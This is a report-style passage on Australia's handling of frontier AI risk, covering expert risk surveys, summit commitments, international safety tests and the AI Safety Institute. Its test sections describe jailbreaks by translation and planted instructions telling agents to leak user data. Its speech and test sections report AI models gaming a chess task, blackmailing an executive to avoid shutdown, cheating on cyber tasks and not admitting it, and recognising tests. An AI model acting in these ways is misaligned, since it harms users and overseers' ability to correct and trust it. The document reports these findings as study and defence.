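About two-thirds of the expected deaths in the lower estimate come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. This probability is the hardest input to check, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.38% chance from a 0.038% chance.

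The choice of safety standard matters even more. The last two rows use British nuclear safety limits, as given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). British regulators call a yearly risk to a member of the public "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million and "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000. Those limits apply to a single plant, so using them here treats all the world's AI as one plant. The superforecasters' estimate is then just under the 1 in 10,000 limit, while the AI experts' estimate is more than five times the limit.

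The same work gives an aviation design standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If AI were a single aircraft flying continuously, this standard would allow about a 1 in 114,000 chance of disaster each year. A 2% risk over 75 years averages 1 in 3,750 a year, about 30 times that limit.

These comparisons all treat 1,000 deaths in one event as equivalent to 1,000 separate deaths. As *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains, safety specialists often distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. People may reasonably be much less willing to accept societal risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that even a 1 in 10^15 yearly chance of killing everyone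 should be unacceptable. The superforecasters' extinction estimate is about 50 billion times that figure.

The figure of 4,000 is therefore close to meaningless, but the gap is harder to dismiss. If the public would accept only 150 deaths a year, the superforecasters' estimates would have to be about 4,000 times too high for AI to meet the standard. Noetel could also have made a simpler argument, without the aircraft comparison or any conversion. Half of his respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even for enormous benefits, and the less worried group of forecasters put the risk at 2%. However, the respondents may not have had 800 million deaths in mind.

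### Sixty-four experts on five threats

Good Ancestors' AI Legislation Stress Test, by Greg Sadler, Luke Freeman and others, came out on 19 August 2025, during a political debate over whether existing law was enough. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presents the test as a response to the government's call for an analysis of legal gaps. Its 64 experts came from universities, law firms and AI labs, and their fields included AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law.

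They assessed five threats, which Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) defines in a submission on cyber security. Three were the misuse of open-weight models, access to dangerous capabilities (such as help with cyber attacks or weapons) and loss of control. Two concerned AI agents:

- Unreliable agents pursue the right goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- Unauthorised behaviour is an agent competently pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The example is an agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research, which resembles what happened at the Medicare statistics portal ten months later.

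The researchers adapted the method of Britain's national risk assessment. For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it happened, and whether current government measures were adequate. Harm counted as moderate from about nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, and as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

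| Threat | Rated current measures inadequate | Thought moderate or worse harm likely | Expected a high impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised behaviour | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

These percentages are shares of the panel, not probabilities. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%, and a high impact meant at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs. 54% of the panel expected a catastrophic impact if loss of control happened.

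*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers' article in The Strategist, gives the panel's overall estimates for two threats. The experts put the chance of harm from dangerous capabilities, their top priority, at 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in costs a year if it happened. They put the chance of loss of control at 10–20%.

The likelihood question asked only about moderate harm or worse, so the answers do not imply a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths. One serious data breach at a large company could cost A$20 million. An expert could think such a breach quite likely, and also think that the worst misuse of AI would kill hundreds of people, without expecting those deaths within five years.

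The researchers also wrote that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, using Britain's risk assessment as a benchmark. The British government had not made that comparison itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a question about loss of control, Jarvis (2026) explained that the 2025 National Risk Register describes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. Jarvis did not cite a loss-of-control scenario with its own likelihood and impact.

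The assessment of Australian measures is the most useful result because it requires less forecasting, and an expert could reach it largely by reading the law. The researchers concluded that no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. They wanted an AI act to cover those risks, but accepted that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in medical devices and aviation. The survey predates both the Institute and the November 2026 announcement of duties for frontier companies, so its percentages don't describe the current situation.

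### Which experts, and how they could know

Good Ancestors was campaigning for an AI act when it surveyed the experts, and people interested enough to take part were probably more worried than average. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the audience's was about 50% before the event. The gap is large even allowing for slight differences in the questions and dates.

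A panel with little knowledge of AI safety would have its own bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and attributes this to their lack of knowledge. It is just as possible that people who are already worried choose to study AI safety, and a survey at a single point in time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

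The studies also share people. Saeri worked on the public surveys, contributed to the Stress Test and led the 2026 study with Graham and Noetel. Sadler, who led the Stress Test, and the Institute's Paul Salmon are among the 2026 study's many contributing authors, most of whom took part in it as experts. When these studies agree, it is partly because they drew on the same small field.

The 2026 study is much larger, and Saeri and colleagues are more open about its limits. With funding from the Commonwealth Bank, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyber attacks if organisations and governments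 added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%.

Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Costly enough fraud could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The financial threshold had been US$10 billion until pilot testing showed that some AI risks already cost more than that every year. Catastrophe meant more than 1,000 deaths in the Stress Test and at least 800 million deaths in the forecasting tournament, so the three sets of probabilities can't be compared directly.

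In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-led the study, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level intolerable. That is true if the estimates are even roughly right. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe had produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the definitions and say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms.

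They also concede that domain experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. They used specialists anyway because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its percentages.

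The experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical rate, than about cybercrime, where forecasters can start from past losses. A superforecaster's record on elections or oil prices is some evidence of good judgement, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and nobody can score these forecasts until most of the century has passed.

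## Australia's commitments at international AI safety summits

Since November 2023, the Australian Government has accepted in writing that an AI catastrophe is possible. It signed statements on AI at summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and helped found an international network of bodies that test AI models. The statements have no legal force, but the ministers' statement from Seoul in May 2024 deals more directly with weapons and loss of control than the safety chapter of the government's National AI Plan, published 18 months later.

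### Bletchley, November 2023

Marles and Husic represented Australia at the first AI Safety Summit, according to FST Media's *Australia signs declaration at AI Safety Summit*. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including Australia, the United States and China, plus the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

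The signatories were most worried about highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They agreed that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. This was a marked change for Husic, whom advocates had criticised in July for dismissing such harm.

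Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, including tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". They also gave developers of frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

These commitments do not legally bind Australia. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate but set no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, and they accept that approaches will differ with national circumstances. A government could claim to have kept the agreement if it studied the risks and decided its existing laws were adequate.

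According to Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Australia also promised to share expertise with Britain's new AI safety institute and to have Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, represent the country on the panel overseeing an international scientific report.

### Seoul, May 2024

Australia agreed to three documents at the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the first two, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the third, a longer Ministerial Statement. China joined the ministers' discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The full texts of all three documents are in the Department of Industry,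 Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The leaders mostly endorsed broad principles. The Statement of Intent lists steps that governments might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests. The list begins with "may include", so no country had to take any of these steps.

The Ministerial Statement is the most specific text on frontier risk that Australia signed at these summits. Ministers recognised two kinds of "severe" risk. The first, an example of misuse, was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second, an example of loss of control, was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

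Ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold once it can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. In the text they signed, ministers agreed to work with companies and researchers "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. This was more cautious than the UK Government's announcement that countries were agreeing to develop shared thresholds.

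Part of the statement hardly applied to Australia. Ministers recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and Australia had no developer of such models. But they also recognised their role in establishing frameworks for the risks of frontier models deployed and used in their countries, and Australians were already deploying and using them. The mandatory guardrails proposed that September would have been such a framework, but the government chose to rely on existing law instead. This broke no promise, since ministers had recognised the role without committing to perform it, but it left Australia with little that could be called a framework for those risks.

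### The network and the later summits

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, introduced the idea of a network of AI safety institutes at Seoul, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The network's ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They met in San Francisco in November 2024 and adopted a mission statement that describes them as technical organisations (ISED, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The network has no power over AI companies. Its members compare methods, run tests together and try to agree on how to interpret the results.

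According to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the US standards agency, members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including that others can reproduce it and that it leads to action. Most of the funding went to research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Governments and charities committed more than US$11 million to this research, including A$2.2 million a year from CSIRO. Deepfakes do real damage, but this research would reveal little about whether a model can help make a weapon. The United States announced a taskforce to test models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but it included only US agencies, so Australia was not part of it.

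Australia was on the steering committee for the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed its closing statement, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The signatories wanted AI to be human-centric, ethical, safe and trustworthy, among other things. They set no thresholds for severe risk, so the Seoul summit's aim of setting them was not met by its deadline. Britain and the United States declined to sign. The statement is no more binding than the earlier ones and contains less for governments to do about frontier models.

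The network met again during the Paris summit, and then in Vancouver in July 2025, where Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on AI-generated content. In December, members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change of name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute described the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. That work is useful but narrower than what ministers aimed for in Seoul, because somebody still has to decide which test results should stop a model's release. NIST expected the network's discussions to continue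 at the next summit, in India in February 2026.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

By July 2025 the network had completed three joint tests. The first, a pilot on Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. It mainly showed that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes could test the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

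*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which Singapore led. It used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each response was acceptable, and another language model judged the same responses to test whether software could do the reviewers' job.

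One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were within roughly 10–15% of the English ones. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% and 14%.

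A common failure was a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The AI judge often accepted these responses because of the warning. It disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases.

Australia ran the Mandarin prompts separately to check whether the computing set-up affected the results. It drew on researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In one Mandarin case, both models flagged that it was wrong to take revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, but neither flagged that selling the drugs was illegal.

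Most of these prompts were about ordinary crime, and neither model was among the most capable of its time. The weakness still matters for catastrophic misuse, because someone refused in English can translate the request with software and try again. Safeguards against weapons requests therefore need to work in every language the model understands.

### Testing agents for leaks and fraud

The third test dealt with AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on data leaks and fraud and one led by Britain on cyber security.

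In the first strand, the researchers gave two agents about 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as one for a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group of innocent requests was vague or carried a hidden risk, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

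Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed about 23%. Even the best results were lower than those for the worst category in the language test. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that safeguards built for conversation don't transfer well to agents.

Australia helped check the English results, proposed extra measures and wrote the Mandarin analysis. Its pass rates show how uneven the safeguards were.

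| Type of task | Model A, English | Model A, Mandarin | Model B, English | Model B, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| Harmful request, data leak | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Planted instruction, fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Planted instruction, data leak | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Vague or risky request, data leak | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

Some of these differences rest on very few tasks. There were only 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, so Model A's fall from 31% to 8% is a drop from four passes in English to one in Mandarin. An agent could also fail without doing harm, because it failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't work the tools. This explains much of Model B's 12% in English.

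Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but couldn't finish it, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved. Both agents refused a phishing request in English but carried it out in Telugu, posing as a Kenyan phone company to get a customer's PIN.

A few agents also identified the test as a simulation. Models recognising tests is a known problem in evaluation. One agent completed a fake identity application and advised that such simulations be used "responsibly and ethically".

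### Testing agents for hacking

Australia had a larger role in the cyber strand. Australia, Britain and the European Union's AI Office tested two openly released models on two sets of hacking puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. One set had 40 professional-level puzzles, and the other had 79 that proved much easier. The agents made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the teams then varied the settings one at a time.

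Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (chunks of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model kept working unproductively until it hit the limit, while the other stopped early in about 40% of its failed attempts. Raising the setting for output randomness lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

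Between 13% and 40% of failures, depending on the model, showed signs of a fault in the test environment. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues warned that such faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. In a safety test, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because officials could clear a model whose hacking ability the test had missed.

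The results are a poor guide to later systems. The findings came out in July 2025, and 11 months later a much newer OpenAI model got into the Medicare statistics portal. Australia gained practice in testing, and its researchers learned how easily a test can mislead. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the second and third tests, although the cyber teams used software from its testing centre.

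### The scientific report and the agreements of May 2026

Fox represented Australia on the expert panel for the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, and Liming Zhu later took over the role. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), Australian contributors included the government's temporary AI expert group, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and the Indigenous-led consultancy Old Ways, New. The Australian Government notes that Good Ancestors also contributed to the November 2025 update.

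Australia was one of more than 30 countries that nominated panel members, and independent experts wrote the report. The main benefit for Australia was that a few Australians followed the evidence closely as it came together. Ministers may not have used what those Australians learned, since governments are not required to act on the report's findings.

In May 2026, Australia signed separate agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said the agreements would give Australia's AI Safety Institute shared testing methods, expertise and "intelligence on the risks of advanced AI systems". He considered the British institute the world leader on frontier risks and expected its first years of experience to directly help Australia's institute. He also presented the agreements as a way for middle powers to work together on global problems.

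These agreements may prove more useful than the declarations, because a small institute can adopt methods that others spent years developing through trial and error. The agreements came two and a half years after Australia said, in November 2023, that it would share expertise with the British institute.

### Eighteen months between Seoul and the Institute

Australia endorsed the texts of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and announced its own AI safety institute in November 2025. Sadler and other campaigners treated the delay as a broken promise, and in March 2025 Sadler called Australia the only Seoul signatory without an institute.

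The text is looser than that. The leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a country with no such effort under way had not clearly promised to start one. Sadler's count also works only if the European Union's AI Office is counted as the national institute for Germany and Italy. Both signed at Seoul, but *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (IAPS, 2024) notes that they take part in the network only through the European Union.

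In May 2024, the government took the position that Australia could join the network without an institute, and that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) would coordinate the work of Australian experts. The network's founders allowed for this by admitting "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. *About us*, from Australia's AI Safety Institute, still describes the Seoul commitment as one to advance the science of AI safety and does not mention a duty to set up an institute.

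That arrangement was enough for the joint tests, in which Australian researchers did respectable work. But the researchers were borrowed, and ministers had no standing team to call when a company released a worrying model. Australia had agreed at Bletchley to develop public sector capability, yet for two years it had little of its own for testing frontier models. Britain, by comparison, set up its institute in 2023, as HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) notes. The critics overstated what Australia had signed but were right about the drawbacks of waiting. When ministers finally announced Australia's institute, one of its tasks was to support the country's commitments under international AI safety agreements, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*.

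### What a country without a frontier laboratory can gain

A sceptic could say that these declarations let ministers look active while committing them to little. Australia has no frontier developer to restrain, so it gave up nothing by agreeing that such developers should be careful. The declarations contain no penalties, and the only promise with a deadline, on risk thresholds, lapsed without consequence.

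Still, a country that imports its AI models has more to gain from shared knowledge than one that builds them. Few Australian officials could have learned to test agents in nine languages on their own, but the network let them learn by contributing one part of a larger project. Domestic critics pressing for an institute could also quote the declarations the government had signed, which are harder for a minister to dismiss than a petition.

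Countries could join the network without signing every summit document. Kenya, a founding member, had signed only the ministers' statement at Seoul, not the leaders' declaration. The practical benefits came mostly from sending people who could do the work.

This kind of cooperation does not give Australia access to a model that its developer wants to keep private, or a right to be told when a model behaves in unintended ways. The leaders at Seoul listed monitoring safety incidents as something they might do together, but no government there committed to making its developers warn the other governments. When an OpenAI prototype got into the Medicare statistics portal two years later, Australia depended on the company to report it.

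## What Australia's AI Safety Institute does and what it lacks

Australia relied on researchers from CSIRO, a university and a few small organisations for its part in the international tests of 2024 and 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which began work in 2026, gave the government a permanent team that tests advanced models, advises ministers and regulators, and commissions research. The institute has about A$7.5 million a year. It has no legal powers, so it can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees.

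### A branch of the industry department

Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute on 25 November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs that the department released under freedom of information law, contains the plans for it. In November, officials called the Institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", but in February they told Charlton that it was not an enforcement body and had "no statutory powers". It can therefore play a key part in regulation only if other agencies act on its advice.

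The Institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division and has four teams. The Emerging AI Risks team tracks new capabilities and the harms that follow from them. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests models. The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from regulators and tracks what they do about each risk.

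Officials expected the Institute to start operating in April 2026 and to be able to test frontier models in-house by the end of that month. It may have started slightly late. On 25 May, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which summarises the agreement with Britain, still described the Institute as "currently being established".

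Kate Conroy became its first general manager in May. The government did not announce her appointment, and ABC News (2026) learned of it from two people not authorised to speak. According to ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, she has a doctorate in philosophy and was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems. She also leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI as a reservist, and according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*, she was expected to keep that role. Paul Salmon was due to join her in July as research lead. Charlton said the staff also included people who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

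The Institute's place in the department creates a possible conflict. The same division prepared the ministers' brief for an April 2026 meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the first aim listed was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The division consulted the Institute on the brief, so staff who may have to report that an Anthropic model is dangerous are working alongside colleagues who are trying to attract the company's money. This is not evidence that anyone has softened a finding. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Ayres told a Senate hearing in June he had no doubts about the department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice", and pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are also inside government departments.

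### What the Institute is supposed to produce

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to support regulators and other agencies, and to shape how people develop, deploy and govern AI.

To test models, the Institute needs access to them, computing power and people who can probe them for weaknesses. It has its own specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO. It assesses what a model can do and how it fails, mainly for ministers and agencies. For example, if testers found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into hospital software, the Signals Directorate could warn hospitals before criminals started using it.

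How much the Institute can learn from these tests depends on its access to the models. It can download open-weight models and can generally buy access to commercial ones like any other customer. But it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, try a version without safeguards or read the company's own test records. These kinds of access are the most useful for judging whether a release is safe.

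The Institute's work with regulators starts from the gaps in the law that they report and from its own monitoring of harms. It gives regulators technical advice, then tracks whether they have acted. For example, if it notices that a popular chatbot has begun to recommend drug doses, it can explain the problem to the medicines regulator and check a few months later what the regulator did. This arrangement is sensible when a regulator is responsible for the risk, but no Australian regulator was responsible for frontier models in training.

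The Institute's broadest goal is to shape AI development and governance. It draws on research and its foreign contacts to advise the government and to take part in the international testing network. The National AI Centre, another part of the department, turns the Institute's findings into guidance for businesses, as the Institute doesn't advise the public directly. This guidance may help a company choose a chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model doesn't have to follow it.

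### Charlton's two horizons

On 14 July 2026, at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney, Charlton gave the fullest account of how the government saw frontier risk. He said the defining question of AI safety was "whether humans remain in control of what AI does".

Charlton divided the government's work into two horizons. The near one covers harms that regulators already understand, such as an unsafe medical device, excessive surveillance of workers or an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain. The further one covers new kinds of risk. He mentioned AI agents acting with less human oversight, AI spreading dangerous biological knowledge, and chatbots influencing the beliefs of millions of people at once, but he placed misalignment "above all" of these.

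Besides the boat-racing game, he used two more recent examples. In one experiment, researchers asked advanced models to beat a powerful chess engine. One losing model reasoned that its task was to win, though not necessarily fairly, and altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In the other, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials.

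These results show that capable models can choose harmful methods that nobody requested. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built situations in which cheating or blackmail would work. Charlton acknowledged this about the blackmail test but argued that it was better to find such behaviour in a simulation than to wait for a real case, which is a good reason to test models. However, he knew about these results because researchers had published them voluntarily, and Australia could not rely on every company to do the same.

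Earlier ministers had treated frontier risk as a smaller part of the subject. Husic had at first dismissed talk of catastrophe. Ayres began with AI's economic opportunities when he introduced the government's coming plan to reporters in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*. Ayres and Charlton's announcement of the Institute also turned soon to the "significant opportunity" in adopting AI. Ayres presented the finished plan as a "careful balance between innovation and protection", according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). That phrase implies a trade-off. Seven months later, Charlton wanted to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals", arguing, as campaigners had in 2025, that people would not use AI they distrusted.

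Charlton was speaking to people who work on AI safety, which explains part of the difference. His policy had also changed less than his language. He thought the government had to respond to frontier risks before the evidence was complete, but he still relied on existing regulators and laws.

Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young report in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Husic welcomed the Institute's work but told Sky News the government had let 12 months "waltz right on past us". He had lost the industry portfolio 14 months earlier. As minister, he had been slow to create an institute himself, which weakens his complaint but does not refute it.

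### The frontier model tests

Charlton said the Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners and had started doing so in its first month. He called it a "national testing capability" and said it was not a think tank. But he didn't name the models, describe the tests or report any results.

The Australian AI Safety Institute released its first publication, a commissioned study of AI agents, in August 2026, so nobody outside government could judge the quality of its own tests during its first few months. The joint international tests that Australia had helped with were public, but most of that work predated the Institute.

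Britain's institute was more open. In July 2026 it reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Publishing a result like this lets other researchers look for flaws in the test and warns businesses not to accept an AI agent's own account of how it completed a task.

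There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help attackers, and a company might share a prototype only in confidence. The Signals Directorate also does much of its work in secret. But the Institute could publish which models it had tested, what kinds of risk it had looked for and how confident it was in the results without helping attackers.

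### What the laboratory memorandums promise

The Institute says it works with frontier laboratories under memorandums of understanding. Ayres signed one with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and one with Microsoft on 23 April. Microsoft builds its own models and sells access to other companies' models.

The Australian Government (2026) published the Anthropic memorandum on the day it was signed. The memorandum's main safety commitment is to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as the Institute to reach a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Anthropic also agreed to explore working with Australian researchers on AI safety. The remaining commitments cover economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service.

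The memorandum has no legal effect, and its text does not commit Anthropic to letting the Institute test a model before or after release. It also does not require either side to share test results or tell the other about an incident.

When it announced the agreement, Anthropic went further and said it would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. These would be valuable because the company learns about a model's behaviour months before any customer does. But a promise in a press release is no easier to enforce than one in a memorandum, and the announcement does not specify which models would be covered or how early this would happen.

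Officials expected more detailed arrangements to follow. In their brief to ministers, they wrote that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate separate collaborations on AI safety or on the public service's use of AI. A later deal could therefore still include terms on access. Ministers were also open to similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

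The Microsoft memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) also published in full, is more specific. It covers exchanges on how companies govern frontier models, including methods for evaluating "high-risk capabilities". If Microsoft has a good test for whether a model can help with a cyber attack, for instance, the Institute could learn how to run it, but this would not give the Institute a right to use the test on an unreleased Microsoft model.

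Microsoft also plans to work with the Institute on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. The researchers would study whether users, particularly young people, become too dependent on them. This is worthwhile work on Charlton's near horizon and the most clearly defined research topic in either memorandum, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control. Microsoft's agreement also has no legal effect.

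Australia had less access than Britain when these agreements began. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney complained in April that the British institute had been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, while Australia had "no such opportunity". She attributed Britain's early access to its institute's much larger budget. Money probably helped, but the British institute also had more than two years' head start. Australia's was barely operating in April, and a developer has little reason to give a dangerous prototype to a team that is still recruiting and buying computers.

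### A study of agents that deal with one another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the August 2026 publication from the Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when AI agents interact, even if each would be safe alone. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published an earlier Gradient Institute report in 2025, it quoted that organisation's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

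The framework sorts systems by how much common authority governs their agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, agents deal with one another over public infrastructure, and nobody is in charge of them all. Reid and colleagues' examples are, respectively, an internal claims-processing system, a shared marketplace and the open internet.

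An insurer could move through all three. It might begin with one agent that reads claims, another that checks them against the policy and a third that approves payments. If the reading agent mistakes flood damage for storm damage, the other two may not catch the error, and the insurer may pay thousands of claims incorrectly. The insurer can see the whole process, add a human check or switch everything off.

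The insurer then connects its system to a marketplace where repair companies' agents bid for work. Those agents might learn to keep their prices high without anyone telling them to. The insurer can withdraw its own agent but can't inspect or retrain the others. The marketplace's operator can do more, because it can monitor bids across the market and suspend a company that breaks the rules.

Finally, the insurer lets its agent search the internet for spare parts. The agent now deals with strangers, some of whom may be running agents designed to deceive it. One might send a false invoice with hidden instructions to reveal customers' details. The insurer has no operator to complain to, so it needs protections it cannot build alone, such as a common standard for proving who runs an agent. It could also decide the savings are not worth the risk.

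This helps a business work out what it can control. It also gives policymakers a list of problems that no company can solve alone, though the report makes no policy recommendations. Reid and colleagues connect several of these problems to loss of control. For example, agents might act too quickly for people to intervene, communicate in ways people cannot follow or copy themselves. The Gradient Institute likewise says the subject is central to keeping control over AI systems.

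The study describes possible failures but does not measure how often they happen. It also treats failures by a single agent mainly as background. The framework would have helped little with the June intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal, because that involved one developer's model and a website.

The report was intended partly for businesses. On the day it came out, *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) introduced it to them for the National AI Centre, using everyday tasks such as booking appointments and checking stock.

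### The alignment project with CSIRO

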